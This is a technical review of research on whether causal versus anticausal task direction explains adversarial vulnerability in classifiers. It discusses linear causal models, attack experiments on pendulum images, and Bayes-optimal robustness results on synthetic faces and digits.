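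One of the six causal datasets closely resembles annotated photographs. It pairs patients' symptoms with a classification of their diseases, and Yao and colleagues count it as causal because the symptoms determine the classification. The test returned "anticausal" for all ten versions. Yao and colleagues suggest that a hidden common cause may affect both variables. The disease itself is an obvious candidate, much as a cat causes both a photograph and, through the photograph, its label.

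They call the image dataset CIFAR-10 anticausal because its builders collected images for ten classes chosen in advance. But they call Clothing1M, another image dataset, causal because the image determines its class, and the test also contradicts that description.

CIFAR-10N is more informative because its workers labelled finished photographs, so the recorded labels are effects of the images. The test result was still "anticausal" again, because of how Yao and colleagues model annotation. They assume that annotators first learn from correctly labelled examples and then label new inputs in a way that approximates the true p(y|x). The test uses the annotators' labels as a stand-in for the true class and checks whether the true class causes the image, whereas Eric's argument is about the recorded label. An object's class can cause a photograph that in turn causes the recorded label, so the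 results do not refute Eric's argument.

The test also assumes no hidden common causes, which excludes self-recording from the start. The researchers themselves describe several datasets on the anticausal list, including one of digit images, as confounded. The test further assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly across the other classes. Human errors seldom are, since someone who mislabels a cat is more likely to call it a dog than a lorry.

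### Consequences for prediction 3

If y is the label that annotators would give, classifying photographs is a causal task, and its well-known adversarial examples count against prediction 3. The attacker changes the photograph too little for annotators to notice, so they would still give the same label. The annotators' labeling mechanism is as stable as premise 1 requires, but the network still makes a mistake. This refutes the 2019 suggestion that adversarial examples in causal tasks might be impossible. It also makes "harder to find" less plausible, because attackers easily find them in image classifiers. A defender of the causal explanation could answer that the network approximates the annotators poorly. That answer gives up premise 2 for the most heavily studied models in the field, and without premise 2 there is little reason to expect any causal model to be robust.

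A defender of the hypothesis could instead take y to be the class of the object in front of the camera. The task is then anticausal, and image classification can remain the hypothesis's main example. But this choice doesn't affect the network. If dictation and annotation produce the same data, the same training procedure produces the same network, with the same weaknesses. The same attacks succeed because an alteration too small to notice doesn't change the right answer under either definition of y.

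Causal direction can therefore affect vulnerability only through the data. For example, anticausal tasks might tend to produce a p(y|x) that is harder to learn or more sensitive to small changes in x. Researchers can examine this without agreeing on what caused the labels, but a fair test of prediction 3 needs tasks whose direction nobody disputes, such as predicting a crystal's conductivity from its structure.

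## How predictors fail when effects are changed and causes are not

According to prediction 1, attacks work by changing effects of the label. Photographs are poorly suited to testing this, because researchers dispute whether the task is causal or anticausal and nobody can list the mechanisms that produce the pixels. Small models with a few known variables avoid both problems. One can calculate exactly what happens to a predictor when someone changes an effect, then check whether neural networks fail in the same way.

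### Setting an input and observing it

In a causal task without confounding, y := f(x, N), where the noise N is independent of x. If someone sets x to a value, N keeps its usual distribution. N also has its usual distribution among the cases where x took that value without any interference, because it is independent of x. Setting x and observing x therefore give the same distribution of y:

p(y|do(x)) = p(y|x)

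In an anticausal task, x := g(y, N). Setting x replaces this line of the model but not the line for y, so y keeps the distribution it already had:

p(y|do(x)) = p(y)

*Entropic Causality and Greedy Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2017) also states that intervening on an effect makes it independent of its cause, but intervening on the cause does not. The second equation also holds when x and y are related only through a third variable.

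In a causal task, a model that has learned p(y|x) from ordinary data stays correct after an intervention on x, but in an anticausal task it stays correct only if x and y are unrelated.

Slightly altering an image is a much milder intervention than do(x), however. An attacker who changes each pixel slightly makes a soft intervention, which replaces x := g(y, N) with x := g(y, N) + δ and leaves most of the information about the class in place. Setting x replaces every image with one chosen in advance, which contains no information about the class, so with ten equally common classes no classifier could be right more than 10% of the time. The second equation therefore shows why p(y|x) can go wrong, but not how far wrong it goes when δ is small. The first equation also holds under soft interventions, provided that whoever changes x does not know the noise in y. It would fail, for example, if someone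 picked only unusually windy towns to move uphill.

To compare predictors under attack, Schölkopf and colleagues use a worst-case risk. Let 𝒫 be the set of distributions that the allowed interventions can produce. The worst-case risk of a predictor g is its average loss under the least favourable of them:

R(g) = max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(y, g(x))]

They interpret adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, as one way to reduce this risk, where 𝒫 contains the possible attacks.

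*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) shows that the causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case squared error in linear models. According to Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), this requires that the inputs include all direct causes of y and that interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily large. The causal function can still be the best choice if a hidden variable affects both x and y. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves this for interventions that remove the confounding and, in linear models, for interventions that create unlimited variation in every direction.

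The result is little help for an image classifier whose inputs are all effects of the class. It has no causes to rely on, so the safest predictor against unlimited interventions gives the same answer for every image. Any useful guarantee for images has to assume a limit on what the attacker can do, and causal direction does not provide one.

### A linear model with a cause and an effect

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Where and How to Attack?*, studied a model whose inputs include both a cause and an effect of y. They wanted to design more realistic attacks, not to test Schölkopf's hypothesis, but their model is a direct way to examine prediction 1. It has four lines, each with its own independent noise:

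x1 := u1
y := a·x1 + u_y
x3 := u3
x2 := b·x3 + c·y + u2

For example, y could be the severity of an infection, x1 the patient's exposure to the germ, x2 body temperature and x3 recent exercise, which also raises body temperature. Let a = b = 1, c = 2, and let every noise term have a variance of 1. Least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest average squared error, then gives

prediction = 0.2·x1 + 0.4·x2 − 0.4·x3

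Exercise does not affect the infection, but it gets a negative weight because a high temperature is weaker evidence of infection in someone who has just been running. A predictor that uses only the cause has a weight of 1 on x1 and 0 on the other inputs.

| Change | Change in y | Change in full prediction | Change in cause-only prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise exposure x1 by 1; x2 follows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
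| Raise temperature x2 by 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Raise exercise x3 by 1; x2 follows | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the attack, in which a drug lowers a fever without treating the infection. The full prediction falls, although the patient is as ill as before. In the third row, exercise raises temperature by 1, and the contributions of temperature (0.4) and exercise (−0.4) cancel. If an attacker changed exercise (x3) and held temperature (x2) fixed, the prediction would move by 0.4, but this would describe a patient who exercised without getting warmer.

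Using x1 alone removes the weakness but makes predictions much less accurate when there is no attack. The cause-only predictor then has an average squared error of 1, compared with 0.2 for the full predictor. Adding a fixed shift s to every patient's temperature raises the full predictor's error to 0.2 + 0.16s², which exceeds 1 only when s is larger than about 2.2. Temperature in this model has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so ignoring it gives a lower error only when the shift is more than about 0.7 standard deviations.

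The break-even point depends on what the attacker knows and can do. An attacker who knows whether each prediction is already too high or too low can push it further in the same direction. The break-even point is then a shift of about 1.5, above which the full predictor is worse. If the attacker sets everyone's temperature to the average value of zero, temperature no longer indicates who is infected. The full predictor's error rises to 1.8, even though the average temperature has not changed.

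### Which inputs carry the weakness

Cai and colleagues extend the example to models that need not be linear. Their Proposition 1 states that, when all the variables are observed, the other inputs add nothing to a prediction of y once we know y's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects, which they call co-parents. In the example, exercise is a co-parent of infection. They prove the proposition by writing the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms and dividing by p(x), which cancels every factor without y.

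A discriminative classifier that learned p(y|x) perfectly would therefore still use effects and co-parents, because they really do help on ordinary inputs.

By Proposition 2, replacing the mechanism of an effect changes p(y|x), but replacing the mechanism of a co-parent does not. This is because the mechanism of an effect contains y, while that of a co-parent does not and so cancels when p(y|x) is calculated, whether or not it has been changed. For example, if a hospital admitted the runners in a marathon, its patients would have exercised far more than usual, but a given temperature and amount of exercise would still imply the same probability of infection.

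Cai and colleagues conclude that an attacker should change effects and leave y and its causes alone, since changing a cause would change the right answer. But p(y|x) can change without causing an error. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.95 to 0.8, a classifier still gives the correct class. Accuracy can also change when p(y|x) does not. Lighting is a co-parent of an object's class, because both affect the photograph. In very dim light the photograph may fit several classes equally well, so even the best possible classifier would make more mistakes.

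### Attacks on measurements and pendulum images

Cai and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated measurements, using linear models and small neural networks to predict y from seven other variables, including two causes, two effects and a co-parent. The attacker could change a chosen variable by 5% to 50% of its range. Changing the co-parent and letting its effects follow did not harm any model's predictions. Changing effects produced large errors, including in adversarially trained models, and changing one effect did about as much damage as changing both.

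The attacks also did more damage when the variables further downstream changed in response. For attacks on the first effect, which is itself a cause of the second, this follows from the simulation's equations. Raising the first effect alone by 1 moves the ideal linear prediction by only 3/18, because the second effect's failure to rise is evidence for a lower y. If the second effect rises as the equations dictate, the prediction moves by 4/18, about a third more.

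The second test used computer-generated pictures of a pendulum and its shadow. The angles of the pendulum and the light together determine the shadow's length and position. The classifier predicted which of 50 intervals contained the pendulum's angle, so the light angle is a co-parent and the two shadow variables are effects. Cai and colleagues attacked each picture using a generative model that estimates the hidden variables. The attacker changes one variable by up to 30% of its range, and the model then updates the variables that depend on it and generates a new picture.

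The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

| Variable changed | Attacker uses the classifier's gradients | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Light angle (co-parent) | 75.3% | 57.7% |
| Shadow length (effect) | 98.6% | 84.2% |
| Shadow position (effect) | 95.0% | 72.2% |

The order of the results fits the theory, but the theory also implies that attacks on the co-parent should fail, and the first row shows that they fooled the classifier three times out of four. A second network, VGG-16, gave nearly the same results.

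Cai and colleagues offer two explanations. The attacker may have used the gradients, which show how the classifier responds to small changes, to find other weaknesses. The generative model's pictures are imperfect, and a classifier trained on perfect ones may misclassify them. To investigate, they made random changes and used the original simulator to draw the new pictures. Changing the light angle then almost never fooled the classifier, while changing the shadow still did.

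The random attacks help separate the two explanations. They use no gradients, yet 57.7% of those on the light angle succeeded when the generative model produced the pictures, compared with almost none when the simulator did. Imperfect pictures therefore seem to account for most of the failures. A slightly misdrawn pendulum could fall in the wrong interval, because the pendulum swings through 45 degrees and each of 50 equal intervals would be only 0.9 degrees wide.

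The simulator results support prediction 1, but a network that simply fails on unfamiliar pictures would produce the same pattern. When Cai and colleagues changed the light angle, they kept it within its training range and the simulator redrew the shadow to match, so the picture resembled the training pictures. Changing only the shadow produced a physically impossible picture unlike any the classifier had been trained on. Moving the light outside its training range would help distinguish the two explanations, because the picture would be unfamiliar but every mechanism would be intact.

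Neither test attacked a cause. In the simulated measurements, the ideal linear predictor would follow a real change in a cause exactly, because both effects would change with it. The pendulum's angle has no causes in the model, so there was none to attack. Cai and colleagues also attacked a classifier that predicts whether a person is young from a photograph of their face. The attack had a success rate of 75.8% against ResNet-50, but it changed five hidden variables together, so the result does not show which kind of variable was responsible.

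### Effects that an attacker cannot reach

The attacks changed the shadow in the picture but not the pendulum. The pendulum's image is also an effect of its angle, so a classifier that relied on that image alone would have been safe from these attacks without using any causes. Relying on effects therefore makes a classifier vulnerable only when an attacker can change those effects.

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) formally analyses what happens when people know how a model will score them and respond by changing some of its inputs, like Schölkopf's loan applicants who move to a richer neighbourhood. A model that uses only causes of the outcome is immune to such gaming.

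Adding effects that the opponent cannot manipulate, along with the other causes of those effects, often improves on a predictor that uses only the target's causes. Among predictors that avoid the manipulable effects and everything downstream of them, the resulting predictor provably has the lowest error under every allowed intervention. In a linear simulation, a predictor that used all inputs did well against weak interventions, but its error rose sharply as the interventions grew. The cause-only predictor had a constant error, and adding the protected effect gave a lower constant error.

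Kühne and colleagues found a similar pattern with a physical device, a tunnel in which sensors measure light from an adjustable lamp. Models had to predict a yes-or-no variable derived from the first infrared sensor, while an opponent altered the readings of the third pair of sensors to make the prediction as low as possible. The opponent could substantially lower only the predictions of the model that used every input. Once the opponent could choose from at least a tenth of the 49 candidate settings, the model with the lowest error used the lamp's colour settings and the second pair of sensors, though those sensors do not cause the target.

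An effect is sometimes worth using for prediction even if the opponent can influence it. In one of their examples, a sensor reports the result y of a fair coin toss, and the opponent controls a switch that makes the sensor report the wrong side with probability p. If p is 0.1, a predictor that uses the sensor can keep its average squared error at or below 0.09, whatever the opponent does. The coin toss has no causes in the model, so the best a cause-only predictor can do is always answer 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. A norm-bounded attack on an image may be closer to this switch than to do(x), since it can disturb the effects of the class but not replace them.

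Credit scoring is an example from outside the laboratory. Companies in the United States charge applicants to be added, in name only, to a stranger's old credit card account with a good payment history. The account's history raises the applicant's score without making the applicant more likely to repay a loan. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category. Excluding these accounts leaves the score's overall accuracy about the same but reduces it for applicants with at most two accounts of their own.

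When nobody is trying to fool the model, it can lose more accuracy than it gains by ignoring effects. Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 real prediction tasks, such as diagnosing diabetes, and tested each model on a different population from the one it was trained on. Models that used every available feature were more accurate in all 16 tasks than models restricted to probable causes. In the five tasks whose features included clear effects of the target, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy on the new population.

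In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that many of the supposed causes in these datasets had unstable relationships with the target, while many other features had stable ones. They suspect that some features were misclassified or that hidden variables interfered. In their own simulation, the cause-only model did better when the relationship between the non-causal features and the target reversed, and did worse when it stayed the same. Also, differences between populations are not chosen to cause errors, unlike an attacker's changes. The 16 tasks therefore do not refute prediction 1, but they suggest that the break-even shift in the linear model matters in practice.

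### Steep mechanisms and unfamiliar inputs

The equation p(y|do(x)) = p(y|x), like the independent mechanisms principle, does not limit how steep a mechanism can be. If a were 100 in the linear model, an error of 0.01 in measuring exposure would change an accurate cause-only prediction by one unit.

The equation also doesn't determine how a learning algorithm should handle inputs that never occur in training but that an intervention could produce. Kühne and colleagues explicitly exclude such inputs from their guarantees. Even within the range of the training data, the opponents in their non-linear simulation found regions where a cause-only model fitted the mechanism badly, though larger training sets reduced the damage.

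These gaps matter especially for adversarial examples because the usual attack on an image classifier searches for a direction in which the classifier's output changes sharply, or for an input unlike its training data.

### Altering the record of a cause

So far, changing x1 has meant changing the patient's actual exposure. But a model receives a record of exposure, such as an answer on a form, and an attacker may find it easier to falsify the record than to change the exposure. If the recorded exposure rises by 1 and nothing else changes, the infection is no worse, but the cause-only prediction rises by 1 and the full prediction rises by 0.2. The full prediction rises less because the predictor gives most of its weight to other evidence, and the patient's temperature has not risen as expected with a real increase in exposure.

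The cause-only predictor can therefore lose its advantage under the kind of attack used on images. Suppose an attacker can change each of the three recorded inputs by up to 0.1, which is an L∞ limit. The full prediction then moves by at most 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.1, and so does the cause-only prediction. With an L2 limit of 0.1, the full prediction moves by at most 0.06 and the cause-only prediction still by at most 0.1. The predictors tie under the L∞ limit only because of the numbers chosen here. Under that limit, the full predictor would be more sensitive than the cause-only predictor with c = 1 and less sensitive with c = 3.

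Prediction 1 also loses its basis when attackers alter records, because the damage depends on how much weight the predictor gives the falsified input, whether that input is a cause or an effect. With equal noise variances, the full predictor's weights on x1 and x2 are in the ratio a to c. If c is 2, falsifying the temperature does twice as much damage as falsifying the exposure by the same amount. If c is 0.5, the weights become 0.8 and 0.4, and falsifying the exposure does twice as much damage.

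Reducing a cause-only predictor's weight on x1 from 1 to a smaller number w makes it less sensitive to falsified records but worse at following real changes. A falsified record that is off by 1 then moves the prediction by w instead of 1. But when exposure really rises by 1, severity rises by 1 and the prediction rises by only w, which leaves an error of 1 − w. The two errors always add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

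Measurement error in the training data leads to a similar compromise. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) analysed a linear model in which x1 causes y, while x2 only shares a cause with x1. If x1 is measured perfectly, least squares gives x2 no weight. When all coefficients and noise variances equal 1, adding measurement noise of variance 1 to x1 lowers its weight from 1 to 0.6 and raises the weight of x2 from 0 to 0.2. Even in a causal task, then, a model trained on noisy measurements relies on an input that does not affect the outcome.

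A record is an effect of what it records. The patient's exposure causes both the infection and the answer on the form, so predicting the infection from the form is strictly a confounded task. Changing the answer does not change the probability of infection, so p(y|do(x)) = p(y). The theorems about causal predictors assume that the attacker changes the exposure itself. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* warns that a predictor chosen for one set of interventions can lose its advantage when the actual interventions differ.

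Editing an image file after the picture is taken changes the record but not the scene. A causal model that gets its input through a sensor, a form or a file can be attacked in the same way. Its best protection may be to check the recorded cause against its effects, as a doctor does when a patient reports heavy exposure but has no fever.

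## Whether inferring a class from its effects is inherently unstable

An attacker who edits an image file changes effects of the class, usually by very little. Prediction 2 is that such small changes can mislead even the Bayes-optimal classifier. When an attack fools a trained network, the Bayes-optimal classifier may be fragile too, or the fragility may be limited to the trained network, in which case better training could in principle help. We can't tell which is true from attacks on trained networks alone, because nobody knows the Bayes-optimal classifier for real photographs.

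### Small errors in effects, large errors in causes

Kilbertus and colleagues base their case for instability on inverse problems, which ask what input produced a given output. An inverse problem is ill-posed if it has no unique solution, or if a tiny change in the output can greatly change the solution. They assume a unique solution and consider only the instability. They quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who recalled that the mathematician Hadamard thought real-life problems were always well-posed, but that researchers later found important ones that were not. Kilbertus and colleagues think this is consistent with their premise that continuous laws govern the world. In their view, the laws are well behaved from cause to effect, and scientists met instability because they were often reasoning from effect to cause.

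Suppose a cause has two components, c1 and c2, and a mechanism turns them into two measurements:

x1 := 1 × c1
x2 := 0.01 × c2

In the forward direction, an error of 1 in c2 changes x2 by only 0.01. Recovering c2 means dividing x2 by 0.01, so an observation error of 0.01 becomes an error of 1 in the inferred cause. For any linear mechanism with an inverse, inversion can multiply an error by at most 1 divided by the smallest singular value, which is the smallest factor by which the mechanism stretches any direction. Here that value is 0.01, so an error can grow at most 100-fold. Petersen and Zech (2025) derive the same quantity in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* when they study how large a fitted model's weights can become. If a cause has infinitely many components, the singular values can shrink towards zero, and then there is no limit on how much an error can grow.

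The best estimate of c2 is usually less sensitive than plain division. Suppose c2 has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and measuring x2 adds normal noise with standard deviation s. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then

0.01 × x2 / (0.0001 + s²)

With almost no noise, this multiplies x2 by 100. With s = 0.01 the factor is 50, and with s = 0.1 it is about 1, because a noisy measurement is unreliable. People who solve inverse problems often do something similar on purpose by adding a penalty instead of just fitting the data as closely as possible, as *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) explains. An optimal estimate is therefore very sensitive only to measurements that are normally almost free of noise, and an attacker can exploit this by adding a disturbance that hardly ever occurs naturally.

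### From the whole cause to its class

A classifier needs to infer only the parts of the cause that determine the class. If the class depends only on the sign of c1, a classifier can read it from x1, and the instability in c2 is harmless. This is why Kilbertus and colleagues could concede that a digit's class may be easy to infer. But if the class depends on the sign of c2, and c2 is usually near 1 or −1, a change of just over 0.01 in x2 can reverse the answer. We can therefore conclude little about classification from an unstable inverse until we know which parts of the cause determine the class.

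Often several parts do. Suppose c1 and c2 are both 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and both measurements have noise with standard deviation 0.1. The optimal classifier relies almost entirely on x1, and an attacker needs a change of about 1 to fool it. If the noise in x2 is instead only 0.0001, x2 is the more reliable clue, so the optimal classifier gives it 10,000 times the weight of x1, and a change of about 0.01 is enough. The mechanism and the causal direction are the same in both cases. A classifier that ignored x2 would also be almost perfectly accurate in both, since the mean of x1 for each class is ten standard deviations from the boundary. Maximizing accuracy can therefore make a classifier fragile for a negligible gain.

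Robustness also depends on the units. If an engineer records x2 in units a hundred times smaller, its values become a hundred times larger, the mechanism scales both components by 1, and the inverse no longer enlarges errors. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) shows more generally that an invertible re-encoding of the inputs leaves the lowest possible error unchanged but can greatly increase the optimal classifier's error under attack. In one example, the points are spread evenly through a unit cube, and the label depends on which half of the cube a point is in. An attacker who can move each point by up to ε can change the answer for a share 2ε of the points. After a re-encoding, that share approaches 100% as the number of dimensions grows. Re-encoding the inputs does not change what caused them, so causal direction cannot explain the difference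 in robustness.

### Hard to compute is not the same as sensitive

Besides factoring, Kilbertus and colleagues give other examples of functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, such as the subset-sum problem. Adding up chosen numbers from a list is easy, but no known efficient method finds which numbers add up to a given total. They also cite Janzing and Schölkopf, who argued in 2010 that the shortest computer program describing the causal direction is shorter than the one describing the reverse. Methods based on this idea can sometimes identify the causal direction from data.

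These analogies suggest that an inverse may take longer to compute or more space to write down, but neither property makes the inverse sensitive to small changes in its input. Kilbertus and colleagues mention f(x) = x + sin(x), whose inverse has no formula in elementary functions. This inverse is also sensitive near x = π, where f is almost flat and an error of 0.001 in the output becomes an error of about 0.18 in x. Halving the sine gives x + 0.5 sin(x), a form of the equation that astronomers solve to find a planet's position in its orbit. Its inverse also has no elementary formula, but its slope is always between 0.5 and 1.5, so inverting it at most doubles an error. Dividing by 0.01 is easy to compute but enlarges errors a hundredfold.

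The Bayes-optimal classifier gives the same answers however long they take to compute, so computational hardness can't make it fragile. Hardness may, however, leave a trained network with a poor approximation of that classifier.

Learning from examples can be ill-posed too. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that identifying a mechanism from data is generally an ill-posed problem, and *Support Vector Machines with Applications* describes classification and regression as inverse problems. This also applies when a model learns to predict an effect from its cause, such as temperature from altitude. The usual remedy, restricting which functions the model can learn, works in either causal direction.

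### When the best classifier is robust

In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) worked out conditions under which the optimal classifier is robust or fragile. Their task is anticausal by construction, although they do not discuss causal direction. Each image is drawn at random from the known distribution of its class, so the class helps to cause the image.

In the simplest case, two equally common classes form round clouds of points with the same spread. The optimal boundary is the plane halfway between their centres. If the clouds are small compared with the distance between their centres, nearly every point stays on the same side of the boundary after any change smaller than half that distance. This holds in any number of dimensions, so having many pixels does not by itself make the optimal classifier fragile.

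Realistic images do not form round clouds. Richardson and Weiss assume that the images of a class lie close to a curved surface with few dimensions, which they approximate with flat pieces. An image on one piece has the form

x := μ + Az + noise

Here μ is the centre of the piece, z holds a few hidden factors, and A determines how each factor changes the pixels. The noise moves the image slightly off the piece.

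Their symmetric theorem covers the case in which the pieces of both classes have the same singular values and the same amount of noise. The proof also assumes that the pieces within each class are well separated. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the optimal classifier chooses the class with the nearest piece. Let D be the smallest distance between a piece of one class and a piece of the other. An image lies almost on its own piece and at least D from the other class. A change of size r moves it at most r from its own piece and leaves it at least D − r from the other class, so the classification stays the same as long as r is less than D/2.

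This guarantee weakens as D shrinks. In the example of cats and dogs with very little noise in x2, the classes lie close to the lines x2 = 0.01 and x2 = −0.01. D is then 0.02, which guarantees robustness only to changes smaller than 0.01. The ill-posedness argument is relevant here because a mechanism that shrinks the features distinguishing the classes also shrinks the gap between the classes.

According to the asymmetric theorem, the optimal classifier is fragile if one class hardly varies in some direction while the other varies freely. Suppose a measurement of graininess averages 0 in two classes of picture, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for "clean" pictures and 1 for "grainy" ones. The two classes are equally likely at about 0.0037 on either side of zero. The optimal classifier labels pictures between those points "clean" and all others "grainy", and it is right about 99.8% of the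 time. But an attacker can make it label any clean picture "grainy" by changing the measurement by 0.004. As the clean pictures become more uniform, the change needed shrinks towards zero. Richardson and Weiss prove a similar result for features that take only a fixed set of values.

The asymmetric case fits Schölkopf's account well. The classifier has learned p(y|x) perfectly, but p(y|x) gives the wrong answer after an intervention that adds a little grain to the image, because the grain doesn't change which class produced the image. In the symmetric case the class also causes the image, yet p(y|x) still gives the right answer after a small intervention. Prediction 2 is therefore true of some anticausal tasks and false of others. The asymmetric case is also a problem for prediction 4, that generative classifiers are more robust, because the fragile classifier here compares the true values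 of p(x|y).

The Bayes-optimal classifier may not be unique. Petersen and Zech show that if the data leave part of the input space empty, a classifier can be optimal on the data and still have adversarial examples in the empty part. Suppose every input lies on a horizontal line, with cats to the right of zero and dogs to the left. A vertical boundary through zero classifies them all correctly, but so does one tilted until it almost coincides with the line. Both classifiers are optimal, but a tiny vertical movement of an input fools only the tilted one. In such cases, being optimal on the data does not determine whether a classifier is fragile. Richardson and Weiss avoid this problem because their noise gives every possible image some probability.

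### Faces and digits from known distributions

Richardson and Weiss fitted their models to photographs of celebrities and to handwritten digits, then drew new images from the models. This gave them 12 face datasets, each divided into classes by an attribute such as smiling, and three datasets of digit pairs. They could calculate the optimal classifier for each dataset, and these classifiers were almost always right.

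They made two versions of the datasets. In the symmetric version, every component had the same small amount of noise. In the asymmetric version, they added one outlier component to each class, whose images were close to the overall average and much noisier.

Richardson and Weiss set no limit on the size of the attacks. They measured how much each image had to change before the classifier changed its answer, and averaged the L2 size of the change over the successful attacks. They attacked the optimal classifier by taking small steps in the direction that most favoured the other class. For the neural networks they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Some checks with this attack on the other classifiers gave similar sizes. For faces, people could barely see the change when the average was below 1.5, but at around 3 the face looked clearly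 different.

| Dataset | Optimal classifier, symmetric version | Optimal classifier, asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Male/Female | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Smiling | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Adding the outlier components reduced the necessary change by about three-quarters or more, even though the class caused the image in both versions. The symmetric results also fit the theory. In the Male/Female dataset, the average distance from an image to the nearest piece of the other class was 6.2, and half of that, 3.1, is close to the measured 3.3.

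Richardson and Weiss then trained three kinds of classifier on the symmetric images: a convolutional network, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and an RBF SVM. A convolutional network is a neural network that applies small filters across an image. An SVM is trained to separate the classes with a wide margin. A linear SVM has a flat boundary, while an RBF SVM compares an image with training examples and can have a curved one. The table shows the average change needed to fool each classifier.

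| Dataset | Bayes-optimal | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional network was highly accurate on all 15 symmetric datasets but less robust than the optimal classifier on every one. The difference was much larger for faces than for digits. Adding layers, adding filters or training on up to a million images did not help noticeably. Adversarial training made the network robust at only one of the settings tested, where it was much less accurate than the optimal classifier.

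With the causal direction fixed, robustness still depended on the distribution of the images and on the learning method. The anticausal direction is therefore not enough to make the best classifier fragile, and it cannot by itself explain why these networks were fragile. The RBF SVM came much closer to the optimum using the same training data, which counts against the objection that anticausal tasks make a robust p(y|x) hard to learn. Richardson and Weiss also found that a network trained on noisy copies of just two face photographs was fragile, even though the optimal boundary in that task is a flat plane and there was no complicated inverse to learn.

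### How far the result extends

Richardson and Weiss deliberately made the symmetric datasets that way, so their results show that a robust optimum is possible for realistic images, but not that real photographs have one. Real photographs may contain asymmetries like the one between clean and grainy pictures, in which case part of a network's fragility could come from the optimum itself.

The synthetic images are also somewhat blurred, so they lack fine texture that a network might exploit in sharp photographs. But they preserve much of what distinguishes the classes, since networks trained on them and tested on real faces were on average only about 5 percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real faces. The experiments involved only two classes at a time, and adding classes can only bring the nearest wrong answer closer. The network was a small reference model from a software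 library for testing attacks, so the results may not hold for newer designs.

The RBF SVM's results are less certain than the others. It was correct on only 86% to 96% of images in ten of the 12 face datasets, so it may have traded some accuracy for robustness. The attack also failed on 8% to 26% of face images despite having no size limit, and the averages exclude these images. They may have been unusually hard to attack, or the attack may have had no clear direction to follow, because an RBF SVM's output becomes nearly flat far from the training examples.

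Richardson and Weiss found the same ranking of classifiers on real images, using five face attributes and ten pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. Fooling the RBF SVM again took larger changes than fooling the network, but on CIFAR-10 the SVM was on average 7% less accurate than the network. Nobody knows the optimal classifier for these images, so the comparison cannot show whether one classifier could match both the network's accuracy and the SVM's robustness.

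*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) compares the classifier that is most accurate on unperturbed data with the one that is most accurate under attack. In various examples, their decision boundaries often lie close together. When they do, giving up accuracy on unperturbed data gains little robustness, though both boundaries could still lie close to many data points.

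### Hidden factors that affect many pixels

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, explain why the optimum might be robust for images. They assume that a small number of hidden factors z produce the image through a matrix W, sometimes followed by a function applied to each pixel. In one version, the class determines the average of the hidden factors and so causes the image, which makes the task anticausal. In the other, the factors produce both the image and the class, so the task is confounded. In both versions, the optimum is robust if the attacker's L2 limit is small compared with the smallest singular value of W.

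The smallest singular value is also the quantity that determined the enlargement of errors in the ill-posedness argument. For the simplest anticausal version, the proof gives the bound

share of images an attack can flip ≤ ε / (√(2π) × smallest singular value)

where ε is the L2 limit and "flip" means turning a correct answer into a wrong one. If the smallest singular value is 0.01, the bound exceeds 100% once ε is above about 0.025, so it guarantees nothing. But a hidden factor in an image, such as the slant of a digit, affects many pixels at once. Digit images in the standard MNIST dataset have 784 pixels, and Javanmard and Mehrabi cite an estimate that about 14 factors account for their variation. If those factors affected the pixels evenly and each pixel had a variance of 1, the smallest singular value would be √(784/14), or about 7.5. An attack with an L2 limit of 1 could then flip at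 most about 5% of images. The condition is stricter for L∞ limits, because small changes to all the pixels add up.

Javanmard and Mehrabi also tested the optimal classifier on images of 0s and 6s drawn from the kind of model Richardson and Weiss used. The attacks did less damage when the model had fewer hidden factors. In single examples, the classifier first failed at an L2 size of 7 with 100 factors, 11 with ten and 22.6 with one. These sizes probably overstate its robustness, because Javanmard and Mehrabi designed the attacks against a separate neural network. When Richardson and Weiss attacked their own optimal classifier for 0s and 6s directly, an average change of about 3 was enough to make it fail.

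A classifier can be fragile even when the optimal classifier is robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that, in their model, a classifier that uses only one pixel is fragile no matter how few hidden factors there are.

### Why training can miss a robust classifier

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that training can favour a fragile network even when a robust one exists. Their data consist of many clusters, each with one of two labels. A random choice of cluster determines both the image and the label, so the label is a coarse property of the image's cause, much like the digit a writer has in mind.

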